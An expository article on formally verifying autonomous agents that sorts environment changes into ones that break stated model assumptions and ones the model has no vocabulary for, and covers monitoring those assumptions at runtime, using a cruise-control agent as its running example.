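# Novelty That Breaks Stated Assumptions and Novelty Outside a Model's Vocabulary in Verified Autonomous Agents

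## What a proof about an autonomous agent assumes about the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or an exhaustive search by computer, to show that a system has a property stated in logic. Engineers apply it to autonomous agents, which are programs that decide and act without human supervision, such as software that controls a car's speed or steers a satellite. Because an agent responds to its surroundings, a proof about it needs a description of those surroundings, called the environment model. The proof holds for the model, and it applies to the actual road or orbit only as far as the model matches it.

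The model can fail to fit the agent's surroundings in two ways. The surroundings may break a stated assumption of the model, as when a driver does something the engineers assumed no driver would do, or they may contain something the model has no term for. A program running alongside the agent may be able to detect the first kind of failure, because the written assumption defines what counts as a breach, but there is no such definition for the second kind.

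### How engineers verify an agent

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without external human control. They reserve the term "rational agent" for software built from goals, beliefs and intentions. Beliefs and goals here are items of data in the program's store.

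*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for verifying such agents. In its design, a control system handles continuous quantities such as speed and distance, while the agent makes the discrete choices. A layer between them turns numbers into yes-or-no facts. For example, the agent either receives the fact "safe to accelerate" or does not, and it never receives the gap to the next car in metres. Percepts are these facts as the agent's sensing reports them.

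A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program, then takes the place of the sensors. Each time the agent asks for input, the model checker supplies every set of percepts that the environment model allows, each on a separate branch, and follows all the branches. If the required property holds on every branch, the engineers have proved it. If it fails on one, they can examine that branch to see how.

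Dennis and colleagues replace the requirement that nothing bad ever happens with a requirement on what the agent believes and chooses. They state explicitly that the resulting guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects on the world. For a car with cruise control, they proved that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is at a safe distance from the car in front. A separate analysis is needed to establish whether the distance is actually safe.

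### A cruise-control agent with four percepts

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, took up the same car, and it serves well as a running example because it is so small. The agent has four percepts:

- `safe`: it is safe for the car to accelerate.
- `at_speed_limit`: the car has reached the speed limit.
- `driver_brakes`: the human driver is pressing the brake.
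- `driver_accelerates`: the human driver is pressing the accelerator.

The agent's goal is to drive at the speed limit. It accelerates when `safe` holds and the driver is touching neither pedal, and it brakes when `safe` no longer holds.

These four names and the names of the agent's actions make up the example's vocabulary. A vocabulary is the set of variables, predicates, object types and events that engineers use to write a model, a specification or a monitor. *Pacti* (2023), a work on assume-guarantee reasoning, describes variables as names that each stand for a concept in the system. In the fuller account of the cruise-control example, *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), the engineer declares the vocabulary as a list of beliefs and a list of actions before writing anything else about the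 environment.

Four percepts can form sixteen possible sets, and the simplest environment model allows all sixteen at every moment. Dennis and colleagues recommend this model because it contains no assumptions about how the world behaves, so the proof covers the agent whatever combination of the four percepts arrives. This includes a driver who brakes and accelerates at once, which a faulty sensor might report. But the model's vocabulary is still limited to those four percepts, which the engineers chose by hand, reading through the code to see which ones could come in.

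Allowing every combination is expensive, since the search can branch sixteen ways each time the agent looks at the world. So engineers add assumptions. Ferrando and colleagues use two:

1. The driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time.
2. The driver accelerates only when it is safe.

The first assumption removes four of the sixteen sets and the second removes two more, which leaves ten. Excluding sets is risky, as Ferrando and colleagues illustrate with a deliberately crude example. Suppose the agent's software crashed whenever both pedals were pressed together. A model checker working under the first assumption would never test that input, so the verification would succeed, but the real system would fail the first time a driver pressed both.

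One more detail of the set-up matters later. The percept `safe` comes out of a calculation, which Dennis and colleagues took from an earlier proof by Loos, Platzer and Nistor. In outline, the car behind is safe if

*x*<sub>f</sub> + *v*<sub>f</sub>²/2*b* + (an allowance for reaction time) < *x*<sub>l</sub> + *v*<sub>l</sub>²/2*B*

where *x* and *v* are position and speed, and the subscripts mark the follower and the leader. The left side is roughly where the follower comes to rest if it brakes at the rate *b*, the least braking it can count on. The right side is where the leader comes to rest if it brakes as hard as any car can, at the rate *B*. Both rates are constants. Dennis and colleagues assume that the calculation is correct and verify the agent on top of it.

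### Assume-guarantee claims

A proof that relies on assumptions has the standard form "if the environment satisfies A, the system satisfies G." Computer scientists call the pair of assumption A and guarantee G a contract. For one version of the cruise-control agent, A is the pair of rules about the driver, and G is roughly that, at any time, the car will eventually either believe it is safe or be braking. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) treats a claim with no assumption as a contract whose A is always true.

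The "if" is the ordinary "if" of logic, written A → G. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines it for a single state of the system. A state satisfies the contract if A is false or G is true in that state. A and G can each be true or false, which gives four cases.

| | A is broken | A holds |
|---|---|---|
| **G fails** | claim true | claim false |
| **G holds** | claim true | claim true |

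Only one cell makes the claim false. When A is broken, the claim is true whatever the system does, so it gives no assurance about what the system will do. If a driver breaks rule 2, for example, the proof is still sound, but it doesn't apply to the situation on the road.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) shows how much freedom this leaves. In synthesis, a computer constructs a program directly from its specification, and a synthesis tool will use any freedom the specification allows. One example in the paper is a flight control system that must work on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the assumption A is false, the specification counts as met, and the system may stop serving planes altogether. Another example is a component that must answer two kinds of request, on the assumption that the two never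 come together. If they come together once, the component may ignore every later request, because A is a condition on the whole run and a single breach makes it false for the whole run.

A system that can influence its environment may also satisfy A → G by making A false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) points out that if A is "false", an assumption no environment can satisfy, every specification becomes trivially achievable. So a proof of A → G is worth little until one knows what A is and how often it holds.

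### From the model to the road

Suppose A is reasonable and the proof is correct. The engineers still have a result about a model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out what has to be added before it becomes a result about a car. They distinguish four things: the real system *w*, the conditions *e* in which it operates, the model *m*, and the materials *x* that went into the design, such as training data or calibration logs. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of *m* and *x*, and engineers can establish it at a desk. An operational guarantee G is a property of *w* and *e*. An assumption A is a condition on all four together, and it links them by this rule:

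(*m*, *x* satisfy Ĝ) and (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x* satisfy A) ⇒ (*w*, *e* satisfy G)

If A fails, Ĝ is still true of the model, but the rule supports no conclusion about the world, including that the car will crash. Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, but the rule as they write it uses A as a sufficient one. A system outside its assumptions may well still behave properly, though there is no proof that it will.

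The A in this rule includes more than the two rules about the driver. It must also include every assumption that ties the model's terms to the things they stand for, such as that `safe` is present only when accelerating really is safe, and that the brakes work when the agent calls for them. Dennis and colleagues' paper gives an example with a search-and-rescue robot. They proved by model checking that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square of the search area. To conclude that the robot will actually find the human, they had to add three assumptions: the sensors are right, the motors put the robot where it believes it is, and the human stays still. Without the third, the proof fails because the robot and the human might never be in the same square at the same time.

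Li and colleagues also require that an assumption be falsifiable, meaning that some state of affairs would break it. When they surveyed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical machinery), they excluded statements that the environment behaves reasonably, because nobody could say what would violate them. They collected 423 assumptions from the rest. Over half of the labels they assigned concerned the model itself, and only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception. That figure is low given how much the cruise-control agent depends on the single word `safe`, but it measures only what researchers write down and cannot show how much their guarantees depend on sensing.

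### Facts and objects that are not on the list

Two further assumptions, both from database theory, are easy to miss because they are usually built into how a program reasons rather than listed as premises.

Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the program has no record of, and cannot derive, counts as false. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a technical report that became a book chapter in 1978, gave the assumption its name and this example, slightly shortened here:

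- The database records that teachers *a* and *b* teach student B.
- It has no record that teachers *c* or *d* teach B.
- Conclusion: *c* and *d* do not teach B.

The last step is invalid in ordinary logic, because a missing record does not show that a fact is false. There is a strong practical case for allowing it, since false facts far outnumber true ones and no airline wants to store every pair of cities that a flight does not connect. But Reiter stresses that the step presumes total knowledge of the domain. It can also produce contradictions. If a database states that an obstacle is in the left lane or the right lane, and the program cannot derive which, the program will conclude that the obstacle is in neither. Reiter proved that such contradictions cannot arise in Horn databases, a large class with simpler rules that cannot express an "either–or" of this kind, though a database without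 contradictions can still be wrong about the world.

The cruise-control agent's rule for accelerating requires that the driver not be braking, and the agent assumes this is true if it has no belief that the driver is braking. If the wire from the brake pedal came loose, the agent would receive no signal when the driver braked and would assume that the driver was not braking.

The other assumption is that the listed objects are the only ones. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, calls it domain closure and sets it beside the closed-world assumption as a separate premise. An example from traffic:

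- The model lists two other vehicles, car 1 and car 2.
- Both are in the left lane.
- Conclusion: every other vehicle is in the left lane.

A program that knows everything about car 1 and car 2 can still be wrong if there is also a motorcycle it hasn't listed. Proofs also assume that their lists are complete. When Dennis and colleagues write that the rescue robot visits "every" square, they mean the nine squares of a three-by-three grid, all of which the model checker has checked. In their satellite example, a leader exchanges messages with four named satellites, and they note that their method cannot verify the system when unknown agents are present.

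### Two drives

If the driver of the cruise-control car presses the accelerator when the car ahead is too close, the agent receives `driver_accelerates` without `safe`, one of the six sets that the model checker skipped. The original agent would still brake. But Ferrando and colleagues in 2018 also tried a version that lets the driver overrule the agent, and the proof for that version needs the assumption that `driver_accelerates` never arrives without `safe`.

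On the second trip nobody touches a pedal. The road is under water and the tyres grip badly, but the formula keeps *b* constant and still rates the distance to the car ahead as safe. The agent receives the set containing only `safe`, which the model checker explored, and neither rule about the driver is broken. One engineer might say that the assumption that `safe` is correct has failed, while another might say that the agent's vocabulary has no term for water.

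## How to tell which kind of novelty one is facing

The two engineers who disagree about the flooded road are using different vocabularies. With the agent's four percepts, all that anyone can write about the flooded road is `safe`, and that is also all that anyone can write about a dry one. The engineer who says that `safe` is no longer correct needs two terms, one for the percept and one for whether accelerating really is safe, and the agent has only the percept. So before sorting a change, an engineer has to settle which model the guarantee rests on and list that model's terms. Three questions then sort the change:

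1. Can one describe the change in the existing vocabulary?
2. If so, does the model permit the change, does a stated assumption exclude it, or does only an unstated assumption exclude it?
3. If not, does the change leave a trace in the variables the agent observes?

A description is good enough for question 1 if it captures everything about the change that could affect the guarantee. One way to check is to use the model's terms to describe the situation before and after the change. If the two descriptions are identical even though something that matters to the guarantee has changed, the model's vocabulary lacks a term for it.

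| Can one describe it? | Next answer | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The model permits it | Permitted change | The driver brakes on a clear road for the first time in a year. The agent receives `safe` and `driver_brakes`. |
| Yes | A stated assumption excludes it | Assumption-violating novelty | The driver accelerates when the car ahead is too close. The agent receives `driver_accelerates` without `safe`. |
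| Yes | Only an unstated assumption excludes it | Breach of an unstated assumption | The car rolls downhill at the speed limit, too close to the car ahead. To save time, an engineer had left `at_speed_limit` without `safe` out of the search, and had not written this down. |
| No | It leaves a trace | Out-of-vocabulary novelty with a trace | Someone has hitched a heavy trailer to the car. `at_speed_limit` arrives much later than usual. |
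| No | It leaves no trace | Out-of-vocabulary novelty without a trace | The road is under water. The agent receives `safe`, as on a dry road. |

Proofs often rely on the two assumptions from database theory without stating them. Suppose a traffic model lists two cars and a third appears. The model already has a term for cars, so the third car breaks only the unstated assumption that the list was complete. An engineer who notices this can repair the model by adding a sentence to it, whereas the trailer and the water require a new term.

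### Parameters, dynamics and variables

The line between what a vocabulary can and cannot describe also appears in Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, who lists three kinds of uncertainty about an environment. Seshia's example is a self-driving car passing a line of five slower cars, any of which might pull out in front of it. Applied to that road, the three are:

- **Parameters.** The engineer knows the variables, such as each car's position and speed, and the equations that govern them, but not some number in the equations, such as how fast a car moves sideways when it changes lane.
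- **Dynamics.** The engineer knows the variables but not how they change. For instance, there may be no reliable rule for when a driver will pull out.
- **Variables.** The engineer does not know everything that is on the road, so some of the variables are missing from the model altogether.

If a car pulls out faster than expected, or for no known reason, an engineer can still describe the event by the car's position and speed. The engineer lacks the terms to describe a change only when the variables themselves are unknown. But a change that can be described may still be hard to handle. Engineers can often estimate an unknown parameter from data, while Seshia considers unknown dynamics and unknown variables much harder.

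Seshia also explains why older work on verification seldom met the problem. A device driver, the program that connects a computer to a printer or a disk, has a well-defined interface through which all influence from its environment must pass. Its engineers can therefore list every relevant variable. Seshia thinks a complete list may be impossible for a self-driving car.

### What is new in the world, in the observations and to the agent

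Question 3 is about the agent's observations. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) gives the most exact definitions here. In its framework, the agent receives only an observation *x* = *P*(*w*), where *w* is the state of the world and *P* represents the sensors and any signal processing outside the agent.

Two functions then measure how much two states of the world differ for the purposes of a given task. *D*<sub>w</sub> compares the states in full, and *D*<sub>o</sub> compares only what the agent would observe of them. Let *E* be the record of every state the agent has been through, whether or not the agent remembers it, and let *w*′ be the present state. Boult and colleagues define three types of novelty:

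- **World novelty:** the smallest value of *D*<sub>w</sub>(*w*, *w*′), over all *w* in *E*, is greater than a threshold δ<sub>w</sub>. In other words, the present state is unlike every earlier one.
- **Observation novelty:** the smallest value of *D*<sub>o</sub>(*w*, *w*′), over all *w* in *E*, is greater than a threshold δ<sub>o</sub>. What the agent observes is unlike anything it could have observed before.
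- **Agent novelty:** the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or it matches it to a special state reserved for novel inputs.

Only an oracle, an imagined judge who knows the full history of the world, can establish world novelty. Agent novelty depends on how the agent is programmed, and an agent that wrongly matches a strange observation to a familiar state detects no novelty.

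Several combinations have their own names. An *imperceptible* novelty is new in the world but not in the observations, like the water on the road. An *ignored* novelty is new in the world or in the observations, but the agent does not treat it as new. The trailer is an example, unless the agent's program tracks how long the car takes to reach the speed limit. In a *faux* novelty, the observation or the agent's reaction is new but the world is not. For example, a momentary glitch might report both pedals pressed while the driver's feet are on the floor. The answer to question 2 is then that a stated assumption has failed, which is correct because engineers wrote the rule about percepts, even though the driver did nothing unusual. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the broken assumption alone whether to check the driver or the wiring.

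Boult and colleagues test their definitions on CartPole, a standard simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state of the world includes gravity (normally 9.8), the strength of a push (10), any sideways force on the cart (normally 0), and masses and lengths. The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It simulates a push in each direction, using fixed values for gravity and the other quantities, and chooses the one with the better predicted result.

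Changed gravity is assumption-violating novelty because the agent's simulation has a term for gravity, so one can describe the change, and the new value contradicts the fixed one. Yet Boult and colleagues were surprised to find that, over a reasonable range of values, the agent balanced the pole just as well as before, even though its simulations were wrong.

*A sideways force* also has a term in the simulation, fixed at 0, so the three questions lead to the same result as for gravity. But performance suffers here because the force changes which push is right. The agent does worse as the force grows, and above 10 its pushes cannot overcome the force, so the pole is bound to fall.

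Suppose there is a second cart and pole that the agent cannot observe and that never affect the first. If something about the second pole changes, the agent has no term for the change and its observations stay the same. The change is imperceptible, and it is harmless unless the task includes noticing it.

Boult and colleagues also mention an invisible pendulum that hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. The agent has no term for a pendulum either, so this novelty is outside its vocabulary, but it would leave a trace because the blows would show up as jumps in the pole's angle.

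Knowing the kind of novelty therefore doesn't tell an engineer how much damage to expect. Boult and colleagues measure damage separately, as "regret", the extra loss an agent incurs compared with the best available action. An engineer also can't answer question 1 from their definitions, which measure distance from past experience regardless of the terms in the agent's model. Changed gravity and a changed second pole both count as world novelties, although the agent has a term for only one of them.

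### Eight types of novelty, and why they do not settle the matter

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, defined novel situations in its programme announcement *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". This definition covers both a driver who breaks a written rule and a flood that the model has no term for, because anyone who builds a model without a term for water implicitly assumes that water will not matter.

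DARPA also offered a first hierarchy of types of novelty and warned that levels might be missing, redundant or in the wrong order. After several revisions, the programme arrived at eight types, which Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) illustrate with chess in *Introduction to open-world AI*. They define each type as "new classes, attributes, or representations" of something, such as objects, agents or agents' actions. A new class needs a new term, but most of the chess examples use only words that every chess player knows.

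*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) provides a second set of examples for the same eight types, using a version of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot at pigs. The normal game includes Air Turbulence, an updraft that lifts passing objects. The table below shows the outcomes the three questions give for a program that knows the ordinary objects and rules of each game. "Rule broken" means that the program has the terms to describe the change, but its rules exclude it.

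| Type | Chess example | Outcome | Angry Birds example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | Depends on the terms | A pig or block has a new colour | Depends on the terms |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | Permitted | A fan blows objects sideways | No term |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | Permitted | The updraft becomes stronger | Rule broken |
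| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | Rule broken | The slingshot is on the right, not the left | Rule broken |
| Interactions | Capturing an opponent's piece removes the agent's own piece | Rule broken | Round wooden objects become magnetic | No term |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward a square | Rule broken | Gravity points upwards | Rule broken |
| Goals | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type | Rule broken | The updraft becomes a downdraft | Rule broken |
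| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | Rule broken | A storm starts once the first bird is dead | No term |

The eight types record which part of the environment has changed, so an engineer who knows that a novelty is an "event" still has to check whether the model has a term for it. The "agents" type, for example, includes both a new chess opening, which is within the rules, and the fan, which the Angry Birds program has no term for. "Interactions" and "events" are just as mixed.

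In the first row, the answer depends on how the program is written. A chess program that calls its columns a to h has no name for a ninth, but one that stores the number of columns can record a 9. The Angry Birds agents can receive each object as an outline with percentages of colours, which is enough to describe a pink pig, but a program that recognises only a fixed list of pigs and blocks could not describe one.

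### New terms and changed rules

A formal language makes it easier to see whether a novelty brings in new terms. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) presents one called T-SAL. It describes an environment by its object types, functions (such as the angle of a pole), actions, events and processes, plus a generator that produces starting situations. In this framework, a novelty is a series of edits to that description. Thirty kinds of edit change how the environment works, and a few more change the starting situations and the scoring.

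Some of the edits add vocabulary. `AddType` introduces a new type of object, `AddFunction` a new property or relation, and `AddEvent` a new event. Others change the behavior of things that already have names. `ChangeProbability` makes an existing event more or less likely, `AddEventEffect` gives it a further consequence, and `RemovePrecondition` allows an action in circumstances that used to rule it out. If the agent's own model uses the same terms as the original description, one can answer question 1 by reading the list of edits.

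Molineaux and colleagues also wrote a formal test for each of the eight SAIL-ON types, and the tests show the same mixture as the games. An edit can count as "object novelty" if it adds a new type of object, adds a new function that applies to objects, or changes the starting values of such a function. In a CartPole world with moving blocks, raising the blocks' starting speed from 1 to 2 and adding a new type of object are both object novelties.

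The SAIL-ON definition of object novelty excludes a further object of an existing type, which the programme calls "instance" novelty. That is reasonable in a test of how well agents learn, since an agent learns little from another block of a familiar type. But a proof about two listed cars can fail when a third arrives, even if the third is an ordinary car. The programme's list of novelties is therefore not a complete list of what can make a proof fail.

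T-SAL does not help with question 3. As Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot describe which parts of the environment an agent can observe, so it cannot express a robot losing its GPS signal. An engineer who wants to answer both questions needs the distinction Molineaux and colleagues draw between edits, as well as the one Boult and colleagues draw between the world and the observations.

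*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) defines novelty much more narrowly than DARPA does. Its method lets a planning agent learn a way round an obstacle when its plan fails. The agent starts with known entities ℰ, predicates ℱ, states 𝒮 and operators 𝒪 (actions with their preconditions and effects). A novelty is a collection of new ones, ⟨ℰ′, ℱ′, 𝒮′, 𝒪′⟩. The new entities, states and operators do not overlap with the known ones (ℰ′ ∩ ℰ = ∅, and so on), and the new predicates are unknown to the agent.

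In Goel and colleagues' running example, an agent in a Minecraft-like world needs rubber from trees to make pogo sticks. A new kind of tree, the rubber tree, appears, and the agent can now get rubber only by placing a tap in front of it, an action it did not have before. Its old way of extracting rubber fails, and the plan stops. Goel and colleagues assume that every novelty stops the plan like this, so their definition covers only one of the five outcomes, out-of-vocabulary novelty with a trace. Under this definition, a driver who breaks a rule about the pedals does not count as a novelty. Two research groups can therefore both report that their agents "handle novelty" and have almost no cases in common.

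### Whose novelty counts

Researchers also disagree about what a novelty is new *to*. In *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021) treat novelty as relative to a particular agent. A thing is novel to an agent that can neither recall it nor derive a description of it from what it knows. If an agent can combine familiar patterns to describe something it has never met, that thing is not novel to it, though it would be to an agent without this ability. Muhammad and colleagues also count a thing as novel in practice if the agent could derive a description in principle but would take too long to do so.

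Their agent works in Polycraft, another variant of Minecraft, and partly does the sorting itself. If a tree of a known type appears in a new place, the agent just updates its records. If its observations contain a symbol it has never seen, such as one for an axe, it infers that there may be a new kind of object. If a prediction fails, for example because chopping a tree with an axe yields more logs than expected, it infers that a known thing may have a new use or effect. The check for new symbols works because the agent's input can contain symbols that are not yet in its vocabulary. The cruise-control agent's sensing produces only four percepts, so the flood cannot appear in its input as a new symbol.

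Boult and colleagues also define novelty relative to an agent, using the record of its experience, and they object to any theory that works by generating novelties. They criticize *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019), which proposes describing an environment by its space, structures, processes and constraints, and then listing the transformations that could change it. Some of Langley's transformations add a category, such as a new species or type of vehicle, or a new process, such as hailstorms. Others only change a parameter, such as turning speed. Boult and colleagues argue that a set of defined worlds and states, together with any list of transformations between them, is by definition a closed world. Such a theory can produce only the novelties that its terms allow, so it must be incomplete.

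Molineaux and colleagues instead define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of who is in them, so that they can fairly compare how well different agents cope with it. If novelty were relative to experience, two agents could face the same novelty only if they had identical histories.

The objection about closed worlds seems right, and T-SAL's inability to express a lost GPS signal is a good example of it. But the alternative partly shares the problem. Someone has to define *D*<sub>w</sub>, and in the CartPole example Boult and colleagues define it over a list of physical quantities that they chose. *D*<sub>w</sub> cannot measure a change in anything missing from that list. They concede that the world may change in ways that even the oracle's assumptions do not cover.

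For someone assessing a proof, the right reference point for novelty is the model that the proof is about, not experience or the history of the environment. A car may have driven on wet roads every winter and still have a model with no term for water. Conversely, a driver who brakes on a clear road for the first time in a year is doing something new, but the model checker has already explored that case.

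Even for a given model, the answer depends on human choices. Molineaux and colleagues report that the way people describe an environment has sometimes changed which of the eight types a novelty belongs to, and that an agent that has learned its own description might sort it differently again. The choice of description can also change whether a novelty counts as a broken assumption or a missing term.

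Two hypothetical cars are each travelling at 30 metres per second on the flooded road. The first has the usual four percepts. The second also receives an estimate of how hard it can brake on the present surface, and its engineers explicitly assume that this rate never falls below 6 metres per second squared. At that rate the car needs *v*²/2*b* = 75 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. The water cuts the rate to 3 metres per second squared, which doubles the stopping distance to 150 metres.

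For the second car, an engineer can describe the flood's effect as a braking rate of 3, which contradicts the stated assumption, so the flood is assumption-violating novelty. For the first car, the only available description is still `safe`, so the same flood is out-of-vocabulary novelty without a trace. If the second car's engineers had assumed a minimum braking rate of only 2, the flood would have been a permitted change, but the car would then have to allow 225 metres for stopping even on dry roads.

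## Writing assumptions down and monitoring them

The engineers of the second car could class the flood as a broken assumption because they had written down a minimum braking rate and the car could estimate the actual one. A monitor is a program that reads events while the agent runs and reports whether any of them breaks a stated condition. It likewise works only if someone has written down the condition in terms of events it receives.

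### What researchers write down

Researchers seldom write assumptions down in a form that a program could check, judging by the survey of cyber-physical systems by Li and colleagues. It covers 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, of which 43 are on verification, 36 on control and 25 on checking systems while they run. Li and colleagues searched each paper for guarantees and for phrases such as "assume" or "provided that". They recorded every assumption, the guarantee it supports and any stated consequences of its failure, and they tried to write the assumption as a formula. Then they tagged it by subject. Some assumptions received several tags, so the 423 assumptions have 637 tags, in four categories. The examples below apply the categories to the cruise-control car.

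| Category | Share of tags | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The stopping-distance formula describes the car accurately enough |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The driver never presses both pedals |
| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes can deliver the rate *b* |
| Interface and estimation (sensing and perception) | 8.5% | The sensors measure the gap ahead to within half a metre |

Assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees, even though missing an obstacle can cause a crash. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it. Nobody can build a monitor for an unstated assumption until someone notices it.

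The broadest tag, "system abstraction", covers 35.5 per cent of the total, but Li and colleagues admit that it may include statements that belong under sensing. The figures may also differ from practice. The engineers of a real car may have written down more than a conference paper contains, since authors leave things out to save pages, or less, since the survey included only papers with explicit guarantees.

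Li and colleagues give one good example. Yang and Ozay designed a controller for a system whose sensor readings sometimes fail to arrive, and proved it safe on the assumption that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive readings go missing. A program can check this assumption by counting the missing readings.

### Computing the assumption that a proof needs

If engineers can model the rest of the system, a computer can work out what to assume, so they don't have to guess. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) showed this with a plane that steers itself along a taxiway.

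A camera photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet estimates from each picture how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller tells the plane to go straight, turn left or turn right. The plane must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Nobody can write down exactly which pictures the network will get right, so Păsăreanu and colleagues left the camera and the network out of the model. They let the estimates take any value and computed which sequences of estimates keep the plane safe.

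The result is the *weakest assumption*. Let *M* be the model of the controller and the plane, *P* the safety property, and Σ the set of events in which the assumption is to be written. The weakest assumption is the condition *A* such that, for any component *N* that might supply the estimates,

*M* combined with *N* satisfies *P* if and only if *N* satisfies *A*,

where *M* keeps every event outside Σ hidden. *A* therefore rules out nothing that it could safely allow. In outline, the computation goes like this:

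1. Add an error state to the model, which the plane enters whenever it breaks *P*.
2. Hide all events outside Σ.
3. Work backwards from the error state, and mark as errors all states from which the plane could reach it before the next estimate arrives.
4. Group together the states that the same visible sequence of events could lead to. If one state in a group is an error, mark the whole group as an error.
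5. Delete the errors. The sequences that remain are the assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues first put both the network's estimates and the plane's actual positions into Σ. The resulting assumption is useful for testing the network, but an onboard monitor usually cannot use it, because the plane does not know its actual position and relies on the network to estimate it. So they computed a second assumption over the estimates alone.

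In the simplest version, with three bands of position and three of heading, this second assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model. The plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. As long as each estimate makes the controller go straight, the monitor raises no alarm. If an estimate makes the controller turn right, the next one has to make it turn left, because going straight or turning right again would lead to an error. The monitor can follow the plane without reading its position because the model fixes how the plane responds to each command.

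The choice of Σ therefore limits what the monitor can detect. Suppose a crosswind pushes the plane to the right while the network keeps reporting that it is on the centre line. Σ includes neither the wind nor the plane's actual position, and the assumption permits this sequence of estimates, so the monitor raises no alarm and the plane can leave the taxiway.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also prove that if Σ is a subset of Σ′, the assumption over Σ permits no more than the one over Σ′. An assumption over fewer events has to be stricter, and sometimes no assumption is strict enough. The cruise-control car is a small example. Suppose that, in the version that lets the driver overrule the agent, the car must never accelerate without `safe`.

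| Events in Σ | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|
| `safe` and `driver_accelerates` | The driver accelerates only when `safe` holds |
| `driver_accelerates` only | The driver never accelerates |
| `safe` only | `safe` always holds |
| `at_speed_limit` only | None is sufficient |

A monitor for the second row would raise an alarm every time the driver touched the accelerator, even on an empty road. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured this problem for the plane, using error rates from running TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures. With the monitor in place, the modelled plane never broke its safety rules, but the probability that the monitor would stop it at some point approached 1 as the journey grew longer. This probability rose more slowly with a more accurate version of the network.

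### Which assumptions a monitor can refute

Even when all the right events are in Σ, some assumptions can fail without any monitor being able to report it, because a monitor has only ever received a finite number of events. *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç) defines the verdicts a monitor can give. It can report that a property is true only once every possible continuation of the run would make it true, and that it is false only once every continuation would make it false.

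| Assumption about the driver | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never presses both pedals | Yes, when both are down | No |
| Eventually releases the accelerator | No | Yes, on release |
| Releases the accelerator after every press | No | No |
| Releases the accelerator within ten seconds of every press | Yes, after ten seconds | No |

An assumption of the form "never X" is broken as soon as X happens, but "eventually Y" can't be refuted at any particular moment, because a driver who has kept a foot on the accelerator for a long time might still lift it. Adding a deadline, as in the last row, makes the assumption refutable, but the engineers then have to choose a number and accept an alarm at eleven seconds.

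Henzinger and Saraç call a property monitorable if, after any finite run, some continuation would still allow a verdict. "Eventually Y" meets this definition because a monitor can confirm it, but not refute it. A monitor can show that a proof has stopped applying only if it can refute one of the proof's assumptions, so knowing that an assumption is "monitorable" is not enough.

The assumption in the third row is not monitorable even in Henzinger and Saraç's sense. Their version is the rule that every request receives an acknowledgement. They show that it can help to assume further that if a second request comes before the first is acknowledged, there will be no more acknowledgements. A monitor that relies on this can report a failure as soon as two requests arrive in a row. But if an acknowledgement then arrives, the further assumption was wrong and the verdict may have been too, so the monitor's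 own assumptions also need checking. Henzinger and Saraç also give an example of two assumptions that each make a property monitorable but lead to opposite verdicts on the same event, which is a risk when separate teams build the monitors.

### The cruise-control experiment

Ferrando and colleagues put a monitor of this kind on the cruise-control agent. They wrote the environment model as a *trace expression*, a formula that defines which sequences of events may occur. Their software uses this formula to generate both the model that the model checker explores and the monitor that runs with the car. The monitor therefore checks the same assumptions that the proof used, without anyone having to translate them by hand again.

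The property they proved was that, once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually either believe it is safe again or be braking. In symbols, with □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and B for "the car believes",

□(B safe → □◇(B safe ∨ B braking)).

No finite run can refute or confirm this guarantee, since the car could still brake later, so a monitor for it would never report anything. But the two assumptions about the driver both have the form "never X", so a monitor can refute them. This is a good reason to monitor a proof's assumptions, even when one cares only about its conclusion.

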